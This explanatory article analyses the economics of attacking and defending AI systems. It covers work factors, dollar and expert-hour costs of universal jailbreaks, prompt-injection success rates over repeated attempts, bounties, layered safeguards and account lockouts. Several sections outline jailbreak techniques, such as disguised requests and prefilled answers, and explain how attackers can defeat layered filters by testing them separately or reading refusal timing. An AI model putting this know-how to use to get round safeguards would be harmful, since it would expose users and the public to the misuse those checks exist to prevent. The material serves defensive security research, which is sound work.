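# Attack Cost, Defence Cost and Recovery in AI Security

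## What is a work factor, and how does it apply to AI systems?

Most AI systems rely on machine-learning models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Attackers trick these models into giving dangerous help, hijack them through the documents they read, corrupt their training data, or copy them. Nobody knows how to make a widely used system immune to all these attacks, so defenders instead ask how much an attack costs, what it takes to make attacks more expensive, and how quickly the owner can recover when one succeeds.

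The *work factor* is the money, time, skill, computing or access an attacker needs to succeed against a given defence. *Defence cost* is everything the defender gives up for protection, including computing, staff, speed, accuracy and legitimate requests that are wrongly refused. *Recovery* covers the period after a successful attack, when the defender detects and contains it, repairs the weakness and returns the system to a state the owner can trust.

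People in computer security have long weighed protection against recovery. In *Computer Security in the Real World*, Butler Lampson argued that perfect defences "cost too much". A safe-deposit box protects jewellery well, but people keep few of their belongings in one because fetching them from a bank is a nuisance. In his view, practical security weighs what protection costs against the risk, which he measured by multiplying the chance of a loss by the expense of recovering from it. When the risk is small enough, people and credit card companies accept it as a cost of doing business.

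### The 1975 principle and its authors' doubts

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder are largely responsible for the work factor's place in computer security. Their 1975 tutorial, "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems", drew on the design of Multics, an early shared computer system. It set out eight design principles, then added two from physical security that they warned applied only imperfectly to computers. One was the work factor principle, under which a designer compares the cost of getting round a mechanism with the resources of a likely attacker. The other was compromise recording, the idea that a reliable record of a break-in can sometimes replace a more elaborate mechanism that would prevent it. For example, if a thief breaks into a flimsy filing cabinet with a strong padlock and takes the papers, the damage reveals the theft, and the owner can change any plans the papers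 contained.

The work factor is easy to calculate when an attacker has no better method than trying every possibility. A password of four lower-case letters has 26 × 26 × 26 × 26 = 456,976 possible values. Someone typing one guess every five seconds would need about 26 days to try them all, and on average half that to find the right one. A computer that tests a million guesses a second would need less than half a second to try them all. The password is adequate against the person typing but not against the computer, which is why the principle involves comparing the work factor with the attacker's resources. Lengthening the password to eight letters takes the defender four more keystrokes and multiplies the attacker's work by 456,976. There are then about 209 billion possible values, and the same computer would need nearly two and a half days to test them all.

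Cryptographers measure ciphers in a similar way. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *security strength* as a number associated with the amount of work, in operations, required to break an algorithm. It is usually expressed in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work.

Saltzer and Schroeder had difficulty applying this to computers because break-ins seldom went this way. An intruder who cannot guess the password may find a programming error that bypasses the password check, or wait for a hardware fault. The effort then depends on how long it takes to find an error rather than on the figure of 456,976, and they thought that time was very hard to estimate reliably. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* supports their view. It recounts that "tiger teams" (groups that test a system by trying to break into it) had been finding exploitable flaws in one system after another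 in the early 1970s, and that there was too little experience to estimate the effort involved. Compromise recording raised a similar worry, because a break-in leaves a cabinet dented, but an intruder who can alter a computer's data may be able to alter its logs too.

In an *IEEE Security & Privacy* article looking back at the tutorial, Richard E. Smith (2012) found that most analysts and developers had come to embrace both principles, a better outcome than their authors had expected. Event logs had become an essential feature of secure systems, and experience with other kinds of flaw had let people apply work factors well beyond passwords and keys. Smith also noted that the figures for different kinds of weakness often can't be compared directly, which is still a problem. Guessing an encryption key and scanning a network for a vulnerable server both involve trial and error, but they have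 little else in common.

Money is the obvious common unit, and the search for programming errors, which seemed impossible to estimate in 1975, now has a rough price. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) works through the published figures for a campaign in which the AI company Anthropic set its model Mythos Preview to look for software flaws. About a thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each reported finding cost at most about $417 to $833. The run that found the best-known flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, cost under $50, but nobody could have picked out that run beforehand. These figures exclude the time people spent checking the results, and some findings may be duplicates or harmless. They still weaken the 1975 objection considerably, because a defender can estimate the average over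 many searches even though the length of any single search remains unpredictable.

Another part of the objection still holds, even for ciphers. A work factor measures the effort required by the easiest attack found so far. *GAUGE* (2026), a framework for measuring cryptographic strength under different assumptions about cost, states as a formal result that learning of new attacks can only lower a scheme's measured strength, so the measurement is always an upper bound on the true strength. Any figure for the cost of attacking an AI model is also an upper bound, but it is backed by much less scrutiny than standard ciphers have received over decades.

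### From computers to machine learning

In *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot (2018) examined how each of the ten 1975 principles applies to learning systems. On the work factor, Papernot found that early research on fooling classifiers had accounted for the attacker's expenses, but most later work had not. This is probably because later work concentrated on image classifiers, where changing an input is almost instant. Papernot illustrates the problem with the CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs. Making the puzzle very hard for a machine achieves little when human labour to solve large numbers of puzzles is cheap, because the cheapest attack sets the work factor, even if the designer had a different attack in mind.

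Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) revived the principle in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, drawing on experience with working products. The team, mostly at Microsoft Research, had full access to deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. An attacker with that access knows every software component and the model's architecture, parameters and configuration, far more than an outsider normally would. Even so, attacks seldom succeeded at the first attempt.

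That matters because failed attempts take effort and usually happen in view of the defender, who can respond by cutting the attacker off (called a lockout). The paper gives no counts and does not identify the product, so "seldom" is the judgement of one well-placed team, not a measurement. The paper also predates chatbots, and its examples mostly concern computer vision.

From this experience Evtimov and colleagues drew the design rule that attackers should have to commit "a disproportionately large effort to overcome a small defensive effort". The longer password is the ideal case, but their own cases are messier. An attacker who can send pictures straight to an online image-recognition service can swap one picture for another for free, whereas fooling a camera takes carefully positioned projection equipment or a printed pattern whose design requires real knowledge of the model. If the system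 also senses depth, the attacker needs a solid object, which is harder to make and easier for bystanders to notice. All of these obstacles can be overcome, but at some point the object costs more than the deception is worth. Evtimov and colleagues wanted defenders to compare the attacker's gain with the attacker's outlay in this way.

Their findings raise the same doubt about work factors. Many of the weaknesses were in the ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have removed them. If one model let an invalid input through, later models acted on data they could not handle. An attacker who finds such a gap avoids much of the work of fooling a well-defended model, just as the intruder of 1975 avoided guessing the password.

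AI defenders also may not be able to get the favourable ratio the rule asks for. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that the ratio often favours attackers. Researchers can attack a neural network through physical side channels, such as the power a chip draws, with fairly accessible laboratory equipment. To stop these attacks, defenders may need new hardware or changes to the model's architecture, which they then have to integrate into a product. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets the cost of one laboratory demonstration against the cost of permanently protecting a live system, and a criminal attacking that system would face expenses that the laboratory does not. Still, defence plausibly costs more than attack.

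Part of the reason is who moves first. Papernot observed that the work factor is much lower when the defender has to commit to an approach and the attacker can then study it. Watermarks and backdoors show this effect because they are technically almost the same, since both are hidden responses planted in a model through training. An owner who plants a watermark to recognise stolen copies moves first, and the thief can then try to remove it. When an attacker plants a backdoor, the owner moves second. At least in 2018, removing such a response was easier than planting it robustly, so whoever moved last had the advantage. Most AI defences put their owner in the weaker position of moving first. Evtimov and colleagues noted that *adaptive attackers*, who know or learn the defence and change the attack to fit it, had repeatedly beaten defences with high scores on fixed benchmarks.

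### The main attacks on AI systems

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's official taxonomy of attacks. The OECD's summary of the taxonomy lists evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on models that classify or predict. For generative models, which produce text or images, it adds supply-chain attacks, prompt injection, misuse, and attacks on AI agents.

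Evtimov and colleagues mostly discussed evasion, in which an input, such as a road sign with a few stickers on it, leads a model to the wrong answer. The counterpart for generative models is the *jailbreak*, an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should refuse. For example, an attacker might present a request for weapon instructions as a missing chapter in a fictitious technical manual. A *universal jailbreak* works across most requests in a harmful domain. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) count a jailbreak as universal when its *attack success rate* exceeds 75% in at least one of the domains they test. The attack success rate here is the share of target requests on which the jailbreak works.

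In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file, and an AI system that reads the material follows them against the interests of its user or operator. NIST classifies this as indirect prompt injection in its taxonomy. The user is usually the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

*Data poisoning* happens earlier, during training. The attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model misbehaves, perhaps only when a particular trigger appears. The attacker has to commit resources before they can know whether the attack has worked.

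Two further attacks target the model itself. In *model extraction*, the attacker sends many chosen queries and uses the answers to build a copy of the model's abilities or parameters. Papernot pointed out that the attacker can also practise attacks on the copy, because inputs that fool it often fool the original, and the owner doesn't see the failed attempts. *Theft of weights* means taking the numbers that training produced, which in effect are the model. An insider can leak them, or someone can recover them from software on a device. The thief then runs the model privately, where the owner can't monitor or fix it.

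### When an attack pays

An attack is worth attempting only if the chance of success (*p*) times the gain (*G*) exceeds the cost (*C*), or *pG* > *C*. If an attack works once in fifty tries and yields $1,000 when it does, each try must cost less than $20. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, treats this as the basic constraint on anyone who attacks for money. The average gain has to include all the failures, and the cost has to include finding suitable victims and turning access into cash, which is often the hard part. The cost cannot be zero, however automatic the attack looks. If it were, criminals would hit every target continuously, and spam would crowd out all other traffic.

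*Deterrence* is the state in which the condition fails and nobody tries to attack. Whether a defender can reach it depends heavily on how *C* divides between the one-off cost of finding an attack and the cost of each use. If an attack costs $5,000 to find and $1 to use, a single use costs $5,001 in total, but a thousand uses cost an average of $6 each. Universal jailbreaks have this structure because the finder can reuse the same wrapper for many requests at little more than the price of the queries. A prompt injection tailored to one company's email assistant does not, because attacking the next company takes new work. Timm and colleagues found that the cost of finding a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between leading models, but someone who gets one from a forum pays none of that cost.

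What limits reuse is repair. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected providers to have patched the exact wordings in wide circulation, while the underlying mechanism still carried over to new versions. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, had worked out what repair does to an attacker's income for the case of a thief who holds an unreported flaw in widely installed software and robs one victim after another. Let *q* be the chance that any one theft exposes the flaw and leads to a patch. The first theft brings in *pG* on average. The second happens only if the flaw survived the first, with probability 1 − *q*, the third only if it survived both, and so on:

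*pG* × (1 + (1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)² + …) = *pG*/*q*

Schechter and Smith also subtract the expected fine from *pG*. Leaving the fine aside, and adding a cost *c* for each use and a one-off cost *S* for finding the flaw, the attack pays when

(*pG* − *c*)/*q* > *S*

If every use led to a patch, *q* would be 1 and the condition would reduce to the basic test, with *S* + *c* as the total cost. Suppose instead that each use nets $1,000 after expenses and one use in ten leads to a patch. The flaw is then worth $10,000, so a thief who can find one for $8,000 will do so. If the defenders learn to detect and patch it after one use in five, its value falls to $5,000 and the search is no longer worthwhile, even though each theft is as easy as before.

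The work factor enters this condition through *S* and *c*, and through *p*, since a lower chance of success means more attempts for each gain. Recovery enters through *q*. Defence cost does not appear because the attacker does not pay it, but it limits how far the defender can shift the other terms.

The formula assumes that the thief attacks one victim at a time and that a patch can stop him before he reaches them all. Schechter and Smith separately consider a thief who automates the attack and hits everyone before a patch is ready. The important quantity is then the *exposure time*, the interval from a successful attack until the weakness no longer works. Stolen model weights are worse still, because the defender can't patch the thief's copy.

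Whether a work factor deters an attacker also depends on what the attacker wants. Schechter and Smith confined their model to thieves, who will not mount attacks they expect to lose money on, and explicitly distinguished them from terrorists. For someone who wants a model's help with a weapon, *G* has no market price and may exceed any amount they could spend. The 1975 version of the principle is more useful here because it compares the cost of an attack with the attacker's resources and needs no estimate of the gain. A work factor of a few hundred dollars would stop almost none of these attackers, while one of several million would stop most lone actors, though probably not a state.

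## How is the cost of attacking an AI system measured?

Judging whether an attack is worthwhile requires estimating the cost of finding it, the cost of each use, and the chance that it works. Researchers use five measures: queries to the model, computation, dollars, hours of expert work, and the share of targets successfully attacked within a set number of attempts. None can be reliably converted into the others, and each leaves out part of what a real attacker would have to spend.

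Queries are the easiest to count, but they vary a lot in price and in how much attention they attract. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people emailed an AI assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and tried to make it leak a secret. All 6,000 attempts failed. They used $500 worth of model output, about eight cents each, which the assistant's owner presumably paid for, not the attackers. Google suspended an account because so many emails were arriving. Someone who needed thousands of emails to break into a company's assistant would struggle to stay unnoticed, which a query count doesn't measure.

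Most evaluations report an attack success rate at a fixed number of queries, which treats all attacks as equally costly. But one attacker might send the same text a hundred times, while another uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt after every refusal. Both make a hundred queries, although the computing needed for different methods can vary by orders of magnitude. *Risk Under Pressure* proposes measuring attack cost by computing instead, in floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs). It plots risk against the computing an attacker uses, and finds that attack costs differ between categories of harm and that more alignment training does not always make a model safer. This measure leaves out human effort, so a jailbreak that a skilled person writes by hand has almost no measured cost.

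Published dollar figures mostly cover what the attacker pays the model's provider for access, although they could in principle cover every cost, including wages and the risk of getting caught. They also go out of date as computing gets cheaper.

### FAR.AI's dollar metric

Timm and colleagues worked out the most detailed dollar measure of attack cost so far. They developed it for the AI Security Leaderboard, which the research nonprofit FAR.AI launched in July 2026. They imagine an attacker who has a large pool of candidate jailbreaks and doesn't know which ones work. The attacker tries them in random order and stops at the first one that proves universal.

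Confirming that a candidate attack works takes many requests, so the attacker screens each one first. The screen uses 8 harmful requests from one domain, and the attacker drops any candidate that doesn't work on at least half of them. Candidates that pass go on to a confirmation test of 103 requests, where they have to work on at least 75%.

The number 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. The attacker wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a candidate whose true success rate is only 75%, and at least an 80% chance of recognising one whose true rate is 85%. The usual approximation gives

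((1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10)² ≈ 102.6

which rounds up to 103. The 0.10 is the gap between the two rates. An attacker who wanted to tell 75% from 80% would need 441 requests, so the dollar cost depends heavily on how sure the attacker wants to be.

The whole metric is a product:

cost = price per attempt × samples per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

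The 8 screening samples count towards the 103, so a candidate that passes the screen needs 95 more. If a share *s* of candidates passes, the average candidate takes 8 + 95*s* samples.

As an invented example, suppose an attempt costs $0.02, 5% of candidates pass the screen, and 1 in 50 candidates is universal. The average candidate then takes 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 samples. The attacker tests 50 candidates on average, which takes about 638 attempts and costs about $13. Without the screen, every candidate would need all 103 samples, and the search would cost $103.

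The near-duplicate correction accounts for jailbreaks that are minor variations of each other. Timm and colleagues compare the techniques in each pair of candidates and estimate how many distinct successes the pool contains. If ten working jailbreaks amount to only five distinct ones, the correction is 2, which doubles the cost in the example to about $26. They reason that ten variations of one trick are like a single, slightly bigger needle in a haystack, which is harder to find than ten scattered needles.

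This correction isn't obviously right for the attacker they describe. Someone who draws candidates at random will find one of ten near-identical jailbreaks as quickly as one of ten different ones, because only the share of candidates that work matters. The correction makes more sense as an allowance for repair, since one patch could remove all ten variations.

### What the July 2026 test found

Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own. The rest are additions such as an invented persona, transformations such as encoding the text, and follow-up messages. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways, so the team drew 1,000 combinations at random. One experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems with the owner's consent to find weaknesses) built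 another 500 by hand.

The team ran these against four models: Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 in each. To save money, the team tried each candidate on 8 requests, then 24 others, and ran the full 72 only if it had worked on at least half each time. The team therefore did not run the 103-sample confirmation, which is a step the imagined attacker would take.

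Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for the other two models. The full metric gives these costs for finding one:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
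| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives lower figures of $58 for Grok 4.5 overall and $24 for its cyber domain. Each figure is a simple average, the total spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found, and counts near-copies as separate jailbreaks. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain on this average, but on the full metric it is the most expensive of the four that broke. The announcement also overstates the result by describing the $58 attack as getting harmful information in every domain, although neither search found a universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

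The figure "over $14,200" is a lower bound. When no candidate works, the formula divides by zero and gives an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues instead estimate how common universal jailbreaks could be without any appearing in the test. If 0.3% of the pool were universal, a random test of 1,000 candidates would still miss them all about 5% of the time. This upper limit on the share is roughly three divided by the number of candidates tested, and putting it into the formula gives the lowest plausible cost. They are therefore 95% confident that, if the pool contains a universal jailbreak, an attacker searching this way would spend at least $14,200. The true cost could be higher, such as $20,000, or the pool could contain no universal jailbreaks.

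The bound is the same in all twelve cells where the search found nothing, even though the models' prices differ. It therefore mostly reflects the size of the test, and it can't show whether Claude is better protected than GPT. It also applies only to this kind of search. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that withstood the search, to help with cyberattacks.

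Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which is one reason other methods can succeed. Adjusting every candidate in response to the model's answers would have cost too much. They note that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. Leaving them out therefore probably overstates the robustness of Claude and GPT more than that of the other two models. In Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says this was deliberately not the hardest possible test.

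The metric also excludes the cost of FAR.AI's tools, which include the collected techniques and the software that combines and scores them. A beginner without these tools would pay more, while an expert would pay less, at least to the provider. Of the 500 combinations the red-teamer made by hand, 385 (77%) were universal in at least one domain against Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. Someone with the red-teamer's experience would usually succeed within two or three candidates. The dollar figure therefore mostly measures what an attacker spends because they don't know which techniques work, and it excludes the years it takes to learn that.

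Scoring errors also raise the measured cost. Timm and colleagues used automated evaluators to judge whether responses were harmful, and checked them against human labels on 600 responses. The evaluators wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold.

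In biology the evaluators missed a third, so even a jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 67%. This casts some doubt on how well Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did in biology. The misses probably don't fully explain their results, because the team found ten universal biology jailbreaks in the older Grok 4.3. The providers also blocked most plain biology requests before the model answered, more than 80% for Grok 4.5 and at least 97% for Gemini.

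The ranking of the models is more reliable than the prices. With a screen of eight requests, the median cost across the five domains is $164 for Grok and $393 for Gemini. Without the screen, these costs rise to $925 and about $3,300, and with a screen of three requests they fall to $122 and $285. Grok remains the cheapest to break at every setting tested, and Claude and GPT remain at the lower bound.

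The ranking may already be out of date. The security company F5 publishes an index on which a higher score means a more secure model. F5 Labs (2026) gave Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25 in July, while the newer Grok 4.7 High has 93.31 and ranks third on F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. The index measures something different from FAR.AI's cost, but a change that large suggests the July prices may not apply to current Grok models.

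FAR.AI has since tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that it complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they started its answer for it with the same short text each time. Other new leaderboards measure how well refusals hold up, but not the cost of breaking them. For example, the index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) includes a test of refusals under common adversarial techniques.

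### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. This measure includes the skilled labour that FAR.AI's metric leaves out. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. For biological misuse, the time needed rose about 40-fold, from around 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. At a hypothetical wage of $150 an hour, the labour cost would rise from $25 to over $1,000, and the higher figure would be far more than the access fees for breaking Grok 4.5.

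The two times don't measure quite the same thing. Xander Davies, who leads the team that did the work, explained in *State of Jailbreaks* that the expert spent the 10 minutes applying an already public attack to the older model. The later model required the expert to find a new attack. The increase in time is still real for an attacker, but it combines the effect of blocking known attacks with the effect of making new ones harder to find.

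A single pair of models also leaves the size of the increase very uncertain. Suppose an expert has the same chance of success in every hour of searching. Search times then vary so much that, even if two models were equally hard to break, the second would take at least 40 times as long as the first in about 1 of every 41 comparisons. Luck alone therefore probably doesn't explain the result, but on the same assumption, a 90% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 2 to 760. Repeated timings by several experts would narrow this range a lot.

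A single comparison also does not establish a trend for AI models in general. The 40-fold figure covers only biological misuse, where developers have put in particular effort. Davies gave another comparison in which a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also reported that a model's general capability explains less than 10% of the variation in how well it resists jailbreaks, and credited the improvement to investment in safeguards. If that is right, attack times will not rise just because models become more capable. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, including those that took longest to jailbreak.

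The hours an attack takes also depend on who is attacking. Gray Swan is a security company that runs public red-teaming contests. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts 4,508 participants who made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models. Only 1,179 participants ever broke a model. Many of the others probably gave up quickly, but an hour of a top red-teamer's time still achieves much more than an hour of the average participant's.

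### Success after repeated attempts

For prompt injection, developers and testers usually report how often attacks succeed. The more informative reports also show how this rate grows with the number of attempts, since a model can look much safer against one attempt than against many. In Gray Swan's security benchmark of Claude Opus 4.5, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose to 33.6% with 10 attempts and 63% with 100.

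If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success and the attempts were independent, all *k* of them would fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For Opus 4.5, this predicts 38.2% after 10 attempts, not far from the reported figure. After 100 attempts it predicts 99.2%, which is much too high.

Newer models show the same pattern at lower rates. Anthropic's models had nearly reached the best possible score on the old benchmark, so the company replaced it in its July 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Opus 5. The new benchmark measures attack success after 1 and 15 attempts across 28 scenarios. TechFeed reports success rates of 0.2% and 2.0% for Opus 5, and 0.5% and 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. VentureBeat reports a harder case from the Opus 4.6 system card, in which the model operated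 a graphical interface without extra safeguards.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Reported success | Prediction from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

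The formula's predictions are too high every time, most likely because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose each attempt succeeds 10% of the time in half the scenarios and never succeeds in the other half. The average success rate per attempt is 5%, so the formula predicts a 99.4% chance of success within 100 attempts. The real figure would be 50%, because the attacker quickly breaks the easy half and never breaks the rest. Something similar seems to have happened with Opus 4.5. In scenarios where the first 10 attempts failed, each of the next 90 succeeded only about 0.65% of the time on average. Attempts also tend to resemble each other, so a model that resists one version of an attack will often resist the next.

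An attacker who learns from failures could push the curve the other way. Cisco compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over several messages on 15 models. Using several messages raised the success rate from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4 and by more than 54 percentage points against Gemini 3 Pro. But it lowered the rate against all three of Amazon's Nova models, so no general rule converts one rate into the other.

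The attack costs implied by these curves depend on how much the attacker cares about the target. For a criminal who plants one injection where thousands of assistants will read it, only the one-attempt rate matters. At 4.7%, the injection will succeed against about one assistant in 21, and the criminal doesn't care which. Someone targeting a particular company's assistant may find that it is one of the hard cases, where a hundred more attempts achieve very little. Success rates also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed, while safeguards on the graphical interface only reduced the 200-attempt success rate from 78.6% to 57.1%.

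None of these percentages includes the cost of an attempt or the chance that the defender notices and cuts the attacker off. Many developers don't publish how success grows with repeated attempts. When VentureBeat compared the documents for Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3 models, only Anthropic showed this. For the later GPT-5.6 Sol, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average success rate of 3.77% for indirect attacks. As the table above shows, nobody can use an average like that to work out the risk from a persistent attacker.

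### Bounties as a market price

A bounty is a reward for reporting a weakness, and it can put a price on the skill and time that the other measures leave out. Suppose a developer offers $10,000 for a universal jailbreak. If someone claims it the next day, finding one probably cost that person less than $10,000. If nobody claims it for a year, the people who looked probably expected to spend more than that. The developer could roughly estimate the work factor, including labour, by raising the offer until someone claims it.

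An estimate of attack cost based on bounties can be too low or too high. Some researchers work for recognition or enjoyment and will accept less than their time is worth. A criminal who finds a jailbreak may earn more by using or selling it, so a bounty may go unclaimed even though someone has found an attack.

The prize money in a public contest can be far below the cost of the work. Gray Swan (2025) held a month-long contest with AISI in which participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times. The prizes came to $171,800, or about $2.77 per success. If each attempt took one minute, participants earned an average of less than $6 per hour of work. Few skilled people would do this work for the money alone, so $2.77 is far too low an estimate of the cost of a success. It also isn't comparable with FAR.AI's $58 for a universal jailbreak, because a success in the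 contest meant getting a model to misbehave just once.

Red teaming prizes are growing. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the new version offers $300,000 for ways to jailbreak models from leading AI companies. This total would work as a price only if the organiser paid a fixed amount for a clearly defined attack, such as a universal jailbreak in one domain.

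Buyers would also need to agree on how much a given jailbreak is worth. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade jailbreaks by how much capability they give the attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. The cost of finding a jailbreak is a poor guide to any of these. Timm and colleagues, for instance, checked that the harmful answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate. A $100 jailbreak that produces wrong instructions for a weapon could be worth less to an attacker than a $5,000 one that produces correct instructions.

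## Which defences raise the attacker's cost most?

Several defences for AI systems raise the attacker's costs faster than the defender's, though few favour the defender as heavily as a longer password does. In theory, layers of independent safeguards raise the attacker's cost most because their effects multiply. They lose most of that advantage if the attacker can test them one at a time. Hardening one model also achieves little if another would serve the attacker just as well.

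### Layers

Suppose a chatbot has three safeguards: a filter that reads the request, the model's own training to refuse, and a filter that reads the answer. Suppose also that each lets through 1 harmful attempt in 100, and that their mistakes are independent. An attempt then gets past all three with probability 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million. An attacker who sees only the final result needs about a million attempts on average. A fourth safeguard of the same quality would raise this to 100 million, while the defender would pay for just one more filter.

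If the attacker can test each safeguard alone, the attempts needed for each one add instead of multiplying. It takes about 100 attempts to get past the request filter, 100 more to get past the model's training and 100 more to get past the answer filter, for a total of 300. A fourth safeguard would add only another 100. This total holds only if the three solutions still work when the attacker combines them in one message. They may not, since wording that gets past a filter can also confuse the model, so the realistic figure is above 300. *STACK* (2025) found that layer-by-layer attacks can defeat layered safeguards on language models.

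If all refusals look the same, the attacker can't tell which safeguard refused and needs 1,000,000 attempts instead of 300, about 3,300 times as many. Even a partial leak removes most of this protection. An attacker who can recognise only the request filter's refusals can beat that filter in about 100 attempts, keep the wording, and then look for a way past the other two safeguards, which takes about 10,000 more. The total falls from 1,000,000 to 10,100.

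Even when all refusals use the same wording, an attacker may be able to tell from the timing which filter refused. A request filter can refuse almost at once, while an answer filter has to wait for the model to write something. To remove this clue, the provider must delay the early refusals or generate answers it will never show, which gives up part of the benefit of running filters that use little compute first. Identical wording also denies honest users an explanation that would help them rephrase. Hiding the source of a refusal achieves nothing if the attacker can obtain a copy of a safeguard, such as a filter with published weights, and test it privately.

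The other weakness of layers is that their mistakes may not be independent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) measures the value of layers by multiplying their miss rates, and adds that defenders have to correct the result where the mistakes are not independent. The correction can be large. Suppose three safeguards each miss 1 attempt in 100 overall, but 1 attempt in 1,000 falls into a blind spot that all three share, perhaps because their developers trained them on the same examples. The attacker then needs only about 1,000 attempts, instead of the 1,000,000 needed if the mistakes were independent. A fourth safeguard with the same blind spot would add almost nothing. The correlation between the mistakes of any two safeguards in this example is only about 0.1, where 0 means no connection and 1 means identical mistakes.

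Two safeguards that fail on the same requests don't necessarily share a flaw, because some requests may simply be easier to get answered. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examined a stack of seven safeguards and first ran the same attack twice on a model with none of them. The attack got largely the same harmful requests answered both times, with a correlation of 0.62 between the runs. No pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation.

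The study also shows that a safeguard's miss rate depends on the attack. One guard model (a separate model that screens for harmful content) cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 74% to 3%, but a different kind, with a thirtieth of the budget, succeeded against it 19% of the time. Such differences grow much larger when safeguards are combined. Three independent safeguards that each miss 3% of attempts would let through about 1 in 37,000, while three that each miss 19% would let through about 1 in 146. A defender who measured the 3% rate and then faced the other attack would underestimate its success rate against all three safeguards by a factor of about 250.

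### Lockouts and account bans

The number of attempts an attack takes matters more when each attempt is expensive. Evtimov and colleagues recommended lockouts for this reason. A provider can impose them by closing any account whose requests its safeguards flag too often.

Suppose 1,000 attempts cost $50 in queries, the safeguards flag 80% of them, and the provider closes an account after 10 flags. The attacker collects 800 flags and loses 80 accounts. If a new account costs $20, the accounts cost $1,600 and the whole attack costs $1,650, which is 33 times the price of the queries. In general,

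cost per attempt = query price + share flagged × account price / flags allowed

or $0.05 + 0.8 × $20 / 10 = $1.65. Lockouts also make layers more valuable. At $1.65 each, the million attempts against hidden layers would cost $1.65 million, while the 300 attempts against visible ones would cost $495.

The result depends heavily on numbers that the defender doesn't fully control:

| Change to the example | Accounts lost | Cost of 1,000 attempts |
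|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | $1,650 |
| Identity checks raise the account price to $200 | 80 | $16,050 |
| Accounts cost $1 | 80 | $130 |
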